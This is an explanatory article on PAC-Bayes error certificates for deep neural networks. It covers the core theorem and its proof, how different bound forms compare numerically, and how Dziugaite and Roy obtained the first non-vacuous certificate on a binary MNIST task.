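# PAC-Bayes error certificates for deep neural networks: how non-vacuous bounds were obtained and what they show

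## What does it mean to certify a network's error, and when is a certificate vacuous?

A PAC-Bayes error certificate is an upper limit on how often a neural network will err on new data, computed from its training data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a family of guarantees in statistical learning theory that hold with high probability over the random draw of the sample. "Bayes" refers to the two probability distributions over networks, a prior and a posterior, used in the calculation. The theorem behind the method dates from the late 1990s, but for large networks the bounds from learning theory remained worse than the error rate of a coin toss until Dziugaite and Roy's *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). Researchers have since tightened these certificates and extended them to larger models, but they still disagree about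 whether a certificate explains why a network works.

### Risk, sample and confidence

An example is an input, such as an image, paired with its correct label. The theory assumes that all examples, both training and future, are independent draws from one fixed, unknown probability distribution. A predictor is any rule that assigns labels to inputs, such as a neural network with particular weights. Its *true risk* is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the distribution, which cannot be computed because the distribution is unknown. Its *empirical risk* is the fraction of the examples in hand that it mislabels. Both measures count a wrong label as one error and a right label as zero, however close the predictor came to the right answer.

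The certificate depends heavily on the assumption that the data are drawn independently from one distribution. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption, meaning that the future has to resemble the sample in a precise statistical sense.

A certificate is a number B, computed from the sample, with the property

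Pr(true risk ≤ B) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the *confidence parameter*, the allowed probability, over random samples, that the certificate is false. For instance, Dziugaite and Roy's certificates hold with probability 0.965. Dziugaite and Roy allowed 0.025 for the chance that their training images were unrepresentative. They allowed another 0.01 for error in estimating the empirical risk, which they had to estimate from 150,000 random draws of the weights because their certified networks draw new weights for each prediction. By the union bound (the probability that any of several bounds fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities), the total allowance is 0.035.

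If someone repeatedly collected a new training set and ran the whole procedure on it, at most 3.5% of the runs would produce a false certificate. The 3.5% applies to the procedure rather than to any single resulting network, whose true risk is fixed and lies either below B or above it.

### The yardstick: held-out examples

The simplest certificate uses only held-out data. We set aside m examples, train on the rest, fix the predictor, and then count its errors k on the held-out examples. Because the predictor did not depend on these examples, k follows a binomial distribution with m trials and an error probability equal to the true risk. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) defines the certificate as the largest risk p at which the probability of k or fewer errors in m trials is at least δ. The certificate can be false only if k was unusually low for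 the true risk, which happens with probability at most δ.

Suppose a network mislabels 300 of 10,000 held-out images, an empirical risk of 3%. With δ = 0.05, the calculation gives a certificate of about 3.3%. The simpler formula k/m + √(ln(1/δ)/2m) gives 4.2%, which is looser because the formula ignores that the number of errors varies less when the error rate is low than when it is near 50%. If the network makes no errors on the 10,000 images, the certificate is about 0.03%, and it stays above zero for any finite test set.

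Langford calls this test-set bound "essentially, perfectly tight" because, for a predictor with a large enough true risk, it fails on exactly a fraction δ of samples. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) also describes it as tight among test-set bounds for the error count. With 10,000 test images, Dziugaite and Roy obtained an upper limit only 0.005 above the observed error for their ordinary trained networks. Certificates computed from training data should be judged against this standard, and *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) rates the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as still significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary train/test split.

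Langford gives two reasons to use a training-set bound instead of a held-out set. Held-out examples are lost to training, which hurts when data are scarce, and a training-set bound can guide the learning algorithm. Dziugaite and Roy add a third reason, which motivates much of the later literature. A test score is evidence that a network generalizes, but they wanted to know why, and they argue that a theory can explain this only if its bounds are at least non-vacuous.

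### Why training data are harder to use

The test-set bound is not valid for training errors, because it assumes a predictor fixed in advance. Training chooses the predictor using the same examples that it is then scored on. Suppose there are ten examples with two equally likely labels, and 1,024 predictors that each guess at random. Each predictor has a true risk of 0.5 and a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one of them does. If we select a predictor with a perfect score, its zero errors give a bound of 0.26 at δ = 0.05, but its true risk is still 0.5.

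To fix this, we can make the bound hold for all N candidates at once, so that it holds for whichever one the search selects. The union bound does this if each candidate's bound is allowed to fail with probability at most δ/N. In the toy case, this raises the selected candidate's bound from 0.26 to 0.63. The new bound is correct but useless, because guessing is wrong only half the time.

*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) calls a bound *vacuous* when it exceeds the greatest possible loss, which for an error rate is 1. Dziugaite and Roy use the same threshold and call a bound between 0.5 and 1 on a two-class problem "trivial". But on a balanced two-class problem, neither a bound of 0.63 nor one of 1.63 shows that a network does better than random guessing, so it makes sense to call both vacuous.

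In the handier formula, the union bound replaces ln(1/δ) with ln N + ln(1/δ). N is enormous for a neural network. One of Dziugaite and Roy's networks has 471,000 weights, so if each weight is a 32-bit number, ln N is about 10.4 million. With 55,000 training examples, the square-root term alone brings the bound on the error rate to 9.7, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### Counting labellings instead of networks

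Many weight settings label a given sample identically, so a bound that counts each setting separately is looser than it needs to be. Finite-class bounds count hypotheses, whereas VC theory counts labellings (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The *VC dimension* of a class of predictors, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane it is 3. With VC dimension d and m examples, the gap between true and empirical risk is at most of order √((d/m) log(m/d)), for every predictor in the class and every distribution. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021) recount in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* that no bound based on the VC dimension alone can beat the order of √(d/m).

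Whether the certificate is vacuous therefore depends on d/m. Dziugaite and Roy trained each of their networks on 55,000 images from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Upper bound on VC dimension | Ratio to training examples | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 300 units | 326,000 | 26 million | 470 | 1.5% |
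| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 26 million | 470 | 1.8% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 66 million | 1,200 | 1.6% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 56 million | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 121 million | 2,200 | 1.3% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 187 million | 3,400 | 1.5% |

A useful bound needs a ratio well below 1. The last column is just as much a problem for the theory, because the capacity estimate grows sevenfold down the table while the test error hardly changes.

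These VC figures are upper estimates, but the real dimensions are probably still too large to give a non-vacuous bound. Dziugaite and Roy point out that the VC dimension of a network is typically at least its number of weights, and that 72 units in the first layer are too many for MNIST, because with 784 pixels per image they bring 56,448 weights. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) that the usual kind of network, with W weights in L layers, has a VC dimension of at most order WL log W. They also constructed networks whose dimension reaches order WL log(W/L), so this upper bound can't be improved much.

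For decision trees and rule sets, which have modest capacity, Leboeuf and colleagues obtained VC bounds that are almost never vacuous, even with 100 examples. They did this by keeping track of constants, which theorists tend to neglect. They calculate that one well-known bound with a better growth rate than Vapnik's becomes tighter than his only once the sample size exceeds the VC dimension by a factor of around 10^335.

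### Measuring the size of the weights

A second classical approach measures the size of the weights rather than their number. It relies on *Rademacher complexity*, which is how closely the best-fitting predictor in the class agrees with random labels of +1 and −1 on the training inputs, averaged over many random labellings. The complexity is near 0 if the class cannot fit random labels and 1 if it can reproduce any labelling.

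Dziugaite and Roy tested a then-current bound of this kind, based on the *path norm*. This is the sum, over every route from an input pixel to the output, of the product of the absolute weights along that route. A network with 600 hidden units has 470,400 such routes, so the norm can be large even when the weights are small. The bound also depends on the margin, the amount by which the output must clear the decision threshold for an example to count as fully correct. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the bound on the error rate exceeds 1 once the path norm is more than about eleven times the margin.

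Dziugaite and Roy chose conditions that favoured the path-norm bound. They shrank the initial weights by a factor of 400, because the usual starting values made the bound vacuous before training began, and they chose the most favourable margin in hindsight. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, before the training error had fallen much below chance. Penalising the path norm during training kept the bound under 1 only when the penalty was so strong that the network misclassified 20% to 30% of its training images, and even then the bound was no lower than the error rate from guessing. They cautioned that other bounds built on similar assumptions might do better. Nine years later, *Bound to Disagree* (2026) still describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with how well networks generalize.

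### Networks that memorise noise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made this looseness an urgent problem with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, then trained standard image networks without changing any settings. Inception, a network with 1.6 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.8% on test images, no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels, also without extra regularization, it reached 100% training accuracy and about 86% test accuracy. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fit 95.2% of the random training labels. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor.

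Rademacher complexity essentially measures how well a class of networks can fit random labels, so for these networks it is close to 1 and the bound is trivial. More generally, a bound on the gap that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples is the same for the network that learned photographs and the network that memorised noise. The second network has a gap of 90 percentage points, so the bound for the first must be at least that large. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For the MNIST task, that is about 111,000 weights, a third as many as in the smallest network in the table.

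None of this contradicts the mathematics. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that low capacity is necessary for a *guarantee* that covers every possible distribution, and that a network may generalize well without such a guarantee. The experiment also does not undermine bounds that depend on the labels and on the particular solution that training found. Such a bound, like the 2017 certificate, can be small for real photographs and large for noise.

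### What lies outside any certificate

Every bound so far, including the test-set bound, applies only to fresh examples from the *same* distribution. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured how much that condition matters. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and re-ran a decade of published models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model scored 98.4% on the original test set (95% confidence interval 98.1% to 98.6%) and 95.5% on the new one.

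Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder. Years of tuning against the same test images could also have caused such a drop, since it breaks the rule that the predictor must not depend on the held-out data. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and the more accurate models lost less, even though they tended to be newer and so had more chance to adapt to the old test set. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the old ImageNet scores almost exactly. A small difference in how people select photographs can therefore change accuracy by more than the whole margin of a tight certificate.

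Dependence between examples can also make a certificate wrong, and it is harder to detect because it doesn't show up in the error count. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his setting and uses rain forecasts as an example. Consecutive days are not independent, although well-separated ones nearly are. If the 10,000 held-out images above were really 1,000 photographs in ten near-identical copies each, the 300 errors would amount to 30 in 1,000, and the correct certificate would be about 4% instead of 3.3%.

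A certificate bounds the average error over the data distribution, so it does not guarantee a correct prediction on any particular input. For example, a network with a true risk of 3% could misread every 7 written with a crossbar, if such sevens make up 3% of the digits.

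## What does the PAC-Bayes theorem say, and why is it true?

The union bound of the previous section charges every network the same price, ln N for N candidates, because each gets an equal share of the allowed failure probability. But the shares need not be equal. Suppose that before seeing any data we give each predictor h in a countable list a share P(h) of the allowed failure probability δ, with the shares summing to 1. Each predictor's bound may then fail with probability δP(h), so the chance that any of them fails is still at most δ. With n examples, this gives for every h at once

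true risk(h) ≤ empirical risk(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, starts from this inequality and treats ln(1/P(h)) as a description length in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A predictor we thought promising in advance has a large P(h) and so a short description, which makes its penalty in the bound small.

This is still not good enough for neural networks. If the weights are real numbers, any single setting has probability zero and an infinitely long description. If they are 32-bit numbers and every setting has equal probability, the penalty is the same 10.4 million nats as before. The PAC-Bayes theorem avoids this by bounding the risk of a *distribution* over networks instead of the risk of one network. Guedj (2019) traces the idea to remarks by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson in 1997, which David McAllester turned into theorems.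 His *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999) proved guarantees for an arbitrary prior and offered them as an alternative to the VC dimension.

### Prior, posterior and the distance between them

The *prior* P is a probability distribution over weight settings that we fix without using the data on which we evaluate the bound. For a network, it is usually a separate Gaussian (bell curve) for each weight. The *posterior* Q is any distribution over weights that we choose after seeing the data. A *stochastic network* draws a fresh weight setting w from Q for every prediction. R(w) is the true risk of the network with weights w, and r(w) is its empirical risk. The stochastic network's true risk R(Q) and empirical risk r(Q) are the averages of R(w) and r(w) over draws of w from Q.

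The *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = average over w drawn from Q of ln(Q(w)/P(w)),

where Q(w) and P(w) are probabilities or densities. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. It is infinite when Q gives weight to settings that P rules out, and also when P is continuous and Q sits on a single point. This is why the theorem needs a stochastic network if the prior is Gaussian. On a countable list, a posterior concentrated on one predictor h has a KL divergence of exactly ln(1/P(h)), the price in the inequality above.

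If P and Q are both Gaussian and independent across weights, the total is a sum over weights. A weight with prior standard deviation σ, whose mean moves by a distance a and whose standard deviation becomes s, contributes

½ [a²/σ² + s²/σ² − 1 − ln(s²/σ²)].

Moving a weight's mean by one prior standard deviation adds half a nat to the KL divergence. Keeping the mean but shrinking the standard deviation to a tenth of the prior's adds about 1.8 nats. If all 471,000 weights of one of Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST networks needed that precision, the total would be about 850,000 nats, or 15 for each of the 55,000 training images, which is far too many for a useful bound. But a weight whose value hardly matters can keep its prior distribution and add nothing. So the KL divergence depends on how precisely the data must fix the weights, and the number of weights matters only through its effect on that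 total precision.

An example in Catoni's *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) connects the theorem to counting labellings. Take a trained network and let Q be the prior P restricted to the weight settings that label the training sample exactly as that network does. These settings all have the same empirical risk, and KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/p), where p is the share of the prior they occupy. If one in a million networks drawn from P labels the sample this way, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats. A class with VC dimension d can label n points in at most (en/d)^d ways, so if every labelling had an equal share of the prior, the divergence would be at most d ln(en/d). It is smaller than this when training produces a labelling with a large share.

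The names "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian inference, but they mean something weaker in PAC-Bayes. A Bayesian prior expresses beliefs about which weights are correct, and Bayes' rule then fixes the posterior by multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the data. A PAC-Bayes prior is only a reference point, and no formula determines the posterior from it. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, point out that a learnt PAC-Bayes posterior therefore has no "true" posterior to approximate. A badly chosen prior makes the KL divergence large and the certificate loose, but the certificate still holds with the stated confidence.

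### The theorem

One more quantity is needed. The *binary kl* is the KL divergence between two coins with error probabilities p and q:

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when q = p and grows as q moves away from p. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem then reads as follows. Fix a prior P and a confidence parameter δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n ≥ 8 independent examples, every posterior Q satisfies

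kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues credit the original form to Langford and Seeger (2001) and the sharper version above to Andreas Maurer. Let K be the right-hand side. With n = 55,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 9.1, so K = 0.01 allows a KL divergence of about 541 nats, or roughly 780 bits, for the whole network.

The most important feature of the theorem in practice is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for all posteriors at once. We may therefore search through as many posteriors as we like, pick the one with the smallest bound, and still quote that bound. The theorem bounds the average risk of networks drawn from Q, not the risk of the network at the centre of Q. Catoni also proves a version for a single draw w, in which ln(Q(w)/P(w)) replaces the KL divergence and the probability is over both the draw and the sample.

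### Why it holds

The proof has five short steps, and only one of them uses any probability theory about the data.

**One fixed network.** Choose a weight setting w before the data arrive. The number of errors k that it makes on n examples follows a binomial distribution with error probability R(w). Now consider the quantity exp(n·kl(k/n‖R(w))), which is huge when the observed risk is far from the true risk. Such samples are rare, and the rarity almost exactly cancels the size. To get the average over samples, we multiply each value by the binomial probability of k. All powers of R(w) cancel, which leaves

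Σ C(n,k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k), summed over k from 0 to n,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. Each term is the chance that a coin with bias k/n comes up heads exactly k times in n tosses. That chance is typically of order 1/√n, and there are n + 1 terms, so the sum is of order √n. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proves that it lies between √n and 2√n for n ≥ 8. He also shows that the upper limit holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so the theorem covers bounded surrogate losses as well as error counts.

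For each fixed w, the average over samples is at most 2√n, so it stays at most 2√n when we also average over w drawn from the prior P. We then swap the order of the two averages, averaging over the prior first for each sample. Call this inner average X. It is a single number computed from the sample and the unknown true risks, and its mean over samples is at most 2√n.

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. The mean of X is at most 2√n, so X ≤ 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the only step at which the bound can fail, and it doesn't depend on the posterior.

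**Change of measure.** For any function f of the weights and any Q,

average of f under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^f under P).

To see this, rewrite the average under P as an average under Q with the extra factor P(w)/Q(w). The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and the averaged logarithm is the average of f minus KL(Q‖P). Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, attributes the general result to Donsker and Varadhan. Now put f(w) = n·kl(r(w)‖R(w)). The average of e^f under P is X, so

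n × (average of kl(r(w)‖R(w)) under Q) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).

This inequality holds for every Q, including one we chose using the sample, because it follows by algebra alone once X is bounded.

**Convexity.** The binary kl is jointly convex in its two arguments, so the kl between the averages r(Q) and R(Q) is at most the average of the individual kl values. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step. He replaces ln(2n)/(n − 1) with ln(2√n)/n, which roughly halves the logarithmic term. He describes this improvement as unspectacular but significant for the confidence. At n = 10,000, a bound that previously held with failure probability 1/100 now holds with failure probability less than 1/10,000. The gain is small for a large network, because at n = 55,000 it saves about 5.5 nats, while the KL divergence is in the hundreds or thousands.

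### What breaks when the prior has seen the data

The swap of averages is valid only if P is the same for every sample. Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, also identify this swap as the step where the proof uses the independence of prior and data. If P changes with the sample, we can infer nothing about X from the average for a fixed w, because the prior can concentrate on the w whose empirical risk happens to be misleading.

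The theorem's formula can fail if the prior depends on the sample. Take the 1,024 guessing predictors from the previous section, each with a true risk of 0.5. Suppose the prior is chosen after seeing the ten examples, with all its weight on a predictor that got a perfect score, and the posterior is the same distribution. The KL divergence is then zero, and with δ = 0.05 the formula gives an upper bound of 0.38 on a true risk of 0.5. If the predictors guess independently, a perfect scorer exists in about 63% of samples, so the formula fails at least that often instead of 5% of the time. The proof needs the exponential term to average at most 2√10, about 6.3, over samples, but for a perfect scorer the term is exp(n·kl(0‖0.5)) = 2^10 = 1,024.

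A uniform prior over the 1,024 predictors, chosen without looking at the data, adds ln 1,024 = 6.9 nats to the KL term and raises the certificate to 0.69, which is valid but vacuous, as it should be. A prior may depend on data if the certificate is computed on different examples, or if the bound includes a separate penalty for reusing the same ones.

### From the theorem to a number

The theorem bounds the distance between r(Q) and R(Q). To bound R(Q) itself, we use *kl inversion*. The certificate is the largest q for which kl(r(Q)‖q) ≤ K. This q has no closed formula, but kl(p‖q) increases as q moves up from p, so a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval. For an empirical risk of 0.02 and K = 0.01, inversion gives about 0.047.

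Researchers wanted explicit formulas too, partly because a formula with a simple gradient can serve as a training objective. They get one by replacing the binary kl with something smaller that is easy to solve. The best-known replacement is Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(q − p)², which gives the *square-root bound*

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √(K/2).

Apart from the logarithmic term, this is the bound McAllester proved. In the example it gives 0.091, almost twice the value from inversion. Pinsker's inequality, like the simpler test-set formula in the previous section, does not account for how little the error count varies when errors are rare.

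A refined inequality takes this into account: kl(p‖q) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q) whenever p < q. It is stronger than Pinsker's when q is below 1/4. Applied to the theorem, it gives

R(Q) − r(Q) ≤ √(2·R(Q)·K).

The unknown R(Q) now appears on both sides, but this is a quadratic inequality in √R(Q), and solving it gives the *quadratic bound* of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues:

R(Q) ≤ (√(r(Q) + K/2) + √(K/2))².

In the example this is 0.052. Thiemann and colleagues treat the same inequality differently. For any λ > 0, the right-hand side √(2·R(Q)·K) is at most λR(Q)/2 + K/λ. Collecting the terms in R(Q) gives the *lambda bound*, valid for all Q and all λ between 0 and 2 at once:

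R(Q) ≤ r(Q)/(1 − λ/2) + K/(λ(1 − λ/2)).

The best λ is 2/(√(2r(Q)/K + 1) + 1), and at that value the lambda bound equals the quadratic bound. In the example, the best λ is 0.62 and the bound is again 0.052. Introducing λ therefore does not tighten the certificate, but it makes the bound easier to minimise because the right-hand side is convex in Q for a fixed λ.

*Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor, 2026) adds two more lower bounds on the binary kl, which give explicit certificates that are tighter than the quadratic bound everywhere. With r short for r(Q), one certificate is r + K + √(2rK), and the other is the quadratic bound with K replaced by K(1 − r). The table compares all the forms in four situations.

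| Form | r = 0.02, K = 0.01 | r = 0, K = 0.01 | r = 0.30, K = 0.01 | r = 0.02, K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kl inversion | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0.367 | 0.448 |
| Square-root | 0.091 | 0.071 | 0.371 | 0.520 |
| Quadratic, or lambda at its best λ | 0.052 | 0.020 | 0.388 | 1.04 |
| r + K + √(2rK) | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.387 | 0.661 |
| Quadratic with K(1 − r) | 0.052 | 0.020 | 0.372 | 1.02 |

No explicit formula is tightest in every case. When the network fits the data well and K is small, r + K + √(2rK) is nearly exact. The square-root bound, despite its reputation for looseness, is the best explicit form at an empirical risk of 0.30, and also when the posterior has moved far from the prior. In the last column it stays below 1 while the quadratic form exceeds 1. The square-root bound also has the largest region in the map of the tightest formulas in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness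 of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*. Explicit formulas are useful during training, but there is little reason to report a final certificate from one, since inversion is at least as tight as all of them and takes almost no compute.

The second column also shows how the bounds scale at zero empirical risk. Every form except the square root is proportional to K, so with the KL divergence held fixed, these bounds shrink roughly as 1/n, while the square-root bound shrinks only as 1/√n. Alquier stresses this difference because deep networks can often classify their training data perfectly.

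### Catoni's bound and the Gibbs posterior

Olivier Catoni's route is to change the first step of the proof. He replaces n·kl(r(w)‖R(w)) with a function that is linear in r(w), chosen so that the average of its exponential is at most 1 instead of 2√n. For a λ > 0 that we fix before seeing the data, this gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q,

R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−λ·r(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−λ)).

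Since 1 − e^(−x) ≤ x, a slightly looser version is linear in the empirical risk and the KL divergence:

R(Q) ≤ [λ·r(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n] / (1 − e^(−λ)).

The ln(2√n) term is gone, and minimising the first formula over λ gives exactly the kl-inversion bound without that term. In the running example, with n = 55,000 and δ = 0.05, the best λ is about 0.87 and the bound is 0.046. But the best λ depends on the data, and a poor guess loosens the bound, which rises to 0.12 at λ = 0.1. Catoni handles this with another union bound, over a grid of λ values whose shares of δ decrease slowly. With a grid that doubles at each step, the example gives 0.048, slightly worse than the 0.047 from the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem. More generally, Alquier reports that a search for functions to replace the binary kl in the proof suggests that none gives a smaller bound in expectation, apart from the logarithmic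 term.

For fixed λ, we can say exactly which posterior minimises Catoni's bound. Finding it means minimising λ·n·r(Q) + KL(Q‖P), and the change-of-measure inequality holds with equality at one distribution, the *Gibbs posterior*:

Q(w) is proportional to P(w) · e^(−λ·n·r(w)).

Catoni proved the underlying identity in a 2004 work. The same distribution minimises the lambda bound at the same λ. McAllester showed in 2003 that, for a finite class, the optimal posterior for his square-root bound also has this form, but he warned that the search for the right exponent can have several local minima. Thiemann and colleagues alternate between finding the best Q for the current λ and the best λ for the current Q. Each update lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged, and they give conditions under which the procedure reaches the global minimum.

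When the loss counts errors, n·r(w) is the number of training errors, so the Gibbs posterior multiplies a network's prior weight by e^(−λ) for each error. At λ = 0.62 this factor is 0.54. A Bayesian who believed that 2% of the labels are wrong, independently of the image, would use the same formula with a factor of 0.02/0.98, about 1/49. So in an example with an empirical risk of 2%, the lambda bound gives each label much less influence than this Bayesian would, which keeps Q closer to the prior.

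Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026) show in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* that this caution can be necessary. They study a rule that minimises n times the entropy of the training error plus a constant c times KL(Q‖P). With c = 1, the rule gives a Bayesian posterior whose noise level comes from the data. If some distribution close to the prior has a true risk of 10%, this posterior has a true risk near 28% in the worst case, however many examples there are. The excess risk disappears if c grows with the sample size, ideally in proportion to √n. The PAC-Bayes theorem still holds for the overfitted posterior, so its certificate must reflect the higher risk.

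Nobody can write down the Gibbs posterior explicitly for a large network, because normalising it requires an average over all weight settings. Researchers usually restrict Q to Gaussians instead and minimise the bound over their means and standard deviations. Thiemann and colleagues note that this restriction can make the problem non-convex, so an optimiser may stop at a posterior far from the best one. The certificate is still valid, because the theorem holds for every Q.

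## How was the first non-vacuous certificate for a large network obtained?

The idea of training a Gaussian distribution over a network's weights, with a penalty for its KL divergence from a prior, predates the PAC-Bayes theorem. Hinton and van Camp used it in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993) to apply the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that takes the fewest bits to describe together with its errors on the data. In their setup, a sender knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the trained weights and a correction to the network's output for each training case, so the receiver can reconstruct the correct outputs.

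Sending weights at full precision takes many bits, which is wasteful if slightly different weights would work just as well. Hinton and van Camp therefore made the weights noisy, and calculated the message length for a noisy weight with what they called the "bits back" argument. The sender holds a distribution Q for the weight, uses random bits to pick one exact value w from Q, and transmits w in a code built on an agreed prior P. This takes ln(1/P(w)) nats plus a constant for the precision. Once the receiver has the weights and the corrections, they know the whole training set, so they can rerun the sender's learning algorithm to get Q, then work out from Q and w which random bits the sender used. Because the receiver also gets those bits, their length, ln(1/Q(w)) nats plus the same constant, is subtracted from the total. The net length is ln(Q(w)/P(w)), and its average over Q is KL(Q‖P),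 the KL divergence that appears in a PAC-Bayes bound.

Hinton and van Camp tried this on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements of each molecule, with only 105 training cases. Their network had four hidden units and 521 weights. Without noise or a penalty, its squared error on 420 test molecules was 0.967 times the error from guessing the average. With noisy weights, the ratio fell to 0.286. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights, reached 0.317, and a linear regression with its penalty tuned on the test data reached 0.291, so the gain over simpler methods was small.

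A short message suggests good generalization but does not give a numerical bound on the error. The shortest message in this experiment came from a network that did about as well as guessing, with every weight except the output bias equal and negative. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for the minimum description length principle or for their method. They avoided that solution by starting the penalty on the weights at 5% of its full strength and raising it gradually. They also fitted the prior to the weights during training and did not count the bits needed to transmit it. A PAC-Bayes bound would have to account for that fitting.

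### Testing one weight at a time

In *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001), Langford and Caruana bound the error of a distribution of networks around the trained one. The "not" in the title means that they don't bound the error of the trained network itself. They first train a network in the usual way. Then, for each weight, they search for the amount of Gaussian noise that lowers the training accuracy by a set amount, 5% in one experiment and 1% in the other, with all other weights fixed. Noise on every weight does more damage than noise on one, so they shrink all the variances by a common factor until the whole noisy network loses only the set amount. The prior is a Gaussian around zero with the same variance for every weight. They pick this variance from a list after seeing the data and account for the choice with a union bound.

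Langford and Caruana's networks had two hidden units. The training data were 100 examples of a synthetic task, in which only one of 25 inputs carried information about the label, and 200 examples from the public ADULT dataset. The certificates were non-vacuous, and two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best bound then available for an ordinary network. The noise reduced accuracy on new data only slightly, and on the synthetic task by less than the 5% that Langford and Caruana had allowed on the training set. The certificate also roughly indicated when overfitting began. It was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both tasks, while the true risk was lowest after about 6,000 on the synthetic task and 18,000 on ADULT.

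The synthetic network had 25 inputs and two hidden units, which gave it about 55 weights, fewer than its training examples. Dziugaite and Roy explain why the method fails when weights outnumber examples. If a network has far more weights than it needs, hardly any single weight affects the training error. Testing one weight at a time then makes almost every weight seem to tolerate a lot of noise, and it cannot identify the weights that matter jointly.

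The common factor then has to make up for this, which greatly increases the KL divergence. As a rough illustration, suppose each of 471,000 weights can tolerate noise as wide as the prior on its own, and that the effects of independent noise on the output add up like independent errors. Noise on all the weights together is then too strong by a factor of √471,000, or nearly 690. Shrinking every standard deviation by that factor adds about 6 nats per weight to the KL divergence, or 2.8 million nats in total, which is far too much for a non-vacuous bound with 55,000 training images.

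### Minimising the bound by gradient descent

Dziugaite and Roy used gradient descent to find all the noise levels together by minimising the PAC-Bayes bound, instead of testing weights. They began with ordinary training on the two-class MNIST task, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a small random batch of examples. Training started from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.04 and ran for 20 passes through the 55,000 images.

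Gradient descent can't minimize the error count directly because small changes in the weights usually leave it unchanged. Dziugaite and Roy therefore used a surrogate loss, log₂(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), where y is the label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the network's output. This loss is always positive, equals 1 when the output is on the decision threshold, and exceeds 1 for every misclassified image, so its average is never below the error rate. The upper bound therefore remains valid when the surrogate replaces the error count.

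For the posterior Q, they gave each weight its own Gaussian, with a mean that starts at the trained value and a variance that starts at a value set by the size of the weight. The prior P is a Gaussian around the random weights from which training started, since centring it at zero gave much worse bounds. It has a single variance λ for all the weights. The optimisation adjusts every mean, every variance and λ so as to minimise

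surrogate loss of Q + √([KL(Q‖P) + 2 ln(100 ln(0.1/λ)) + ln(π²n/6δ)] / (2(n − 1))),

with n = 55,000 and δ = 0.025. This is the square-root bound with a slightly older logarithmic term and an extra charge for the choice of λ.

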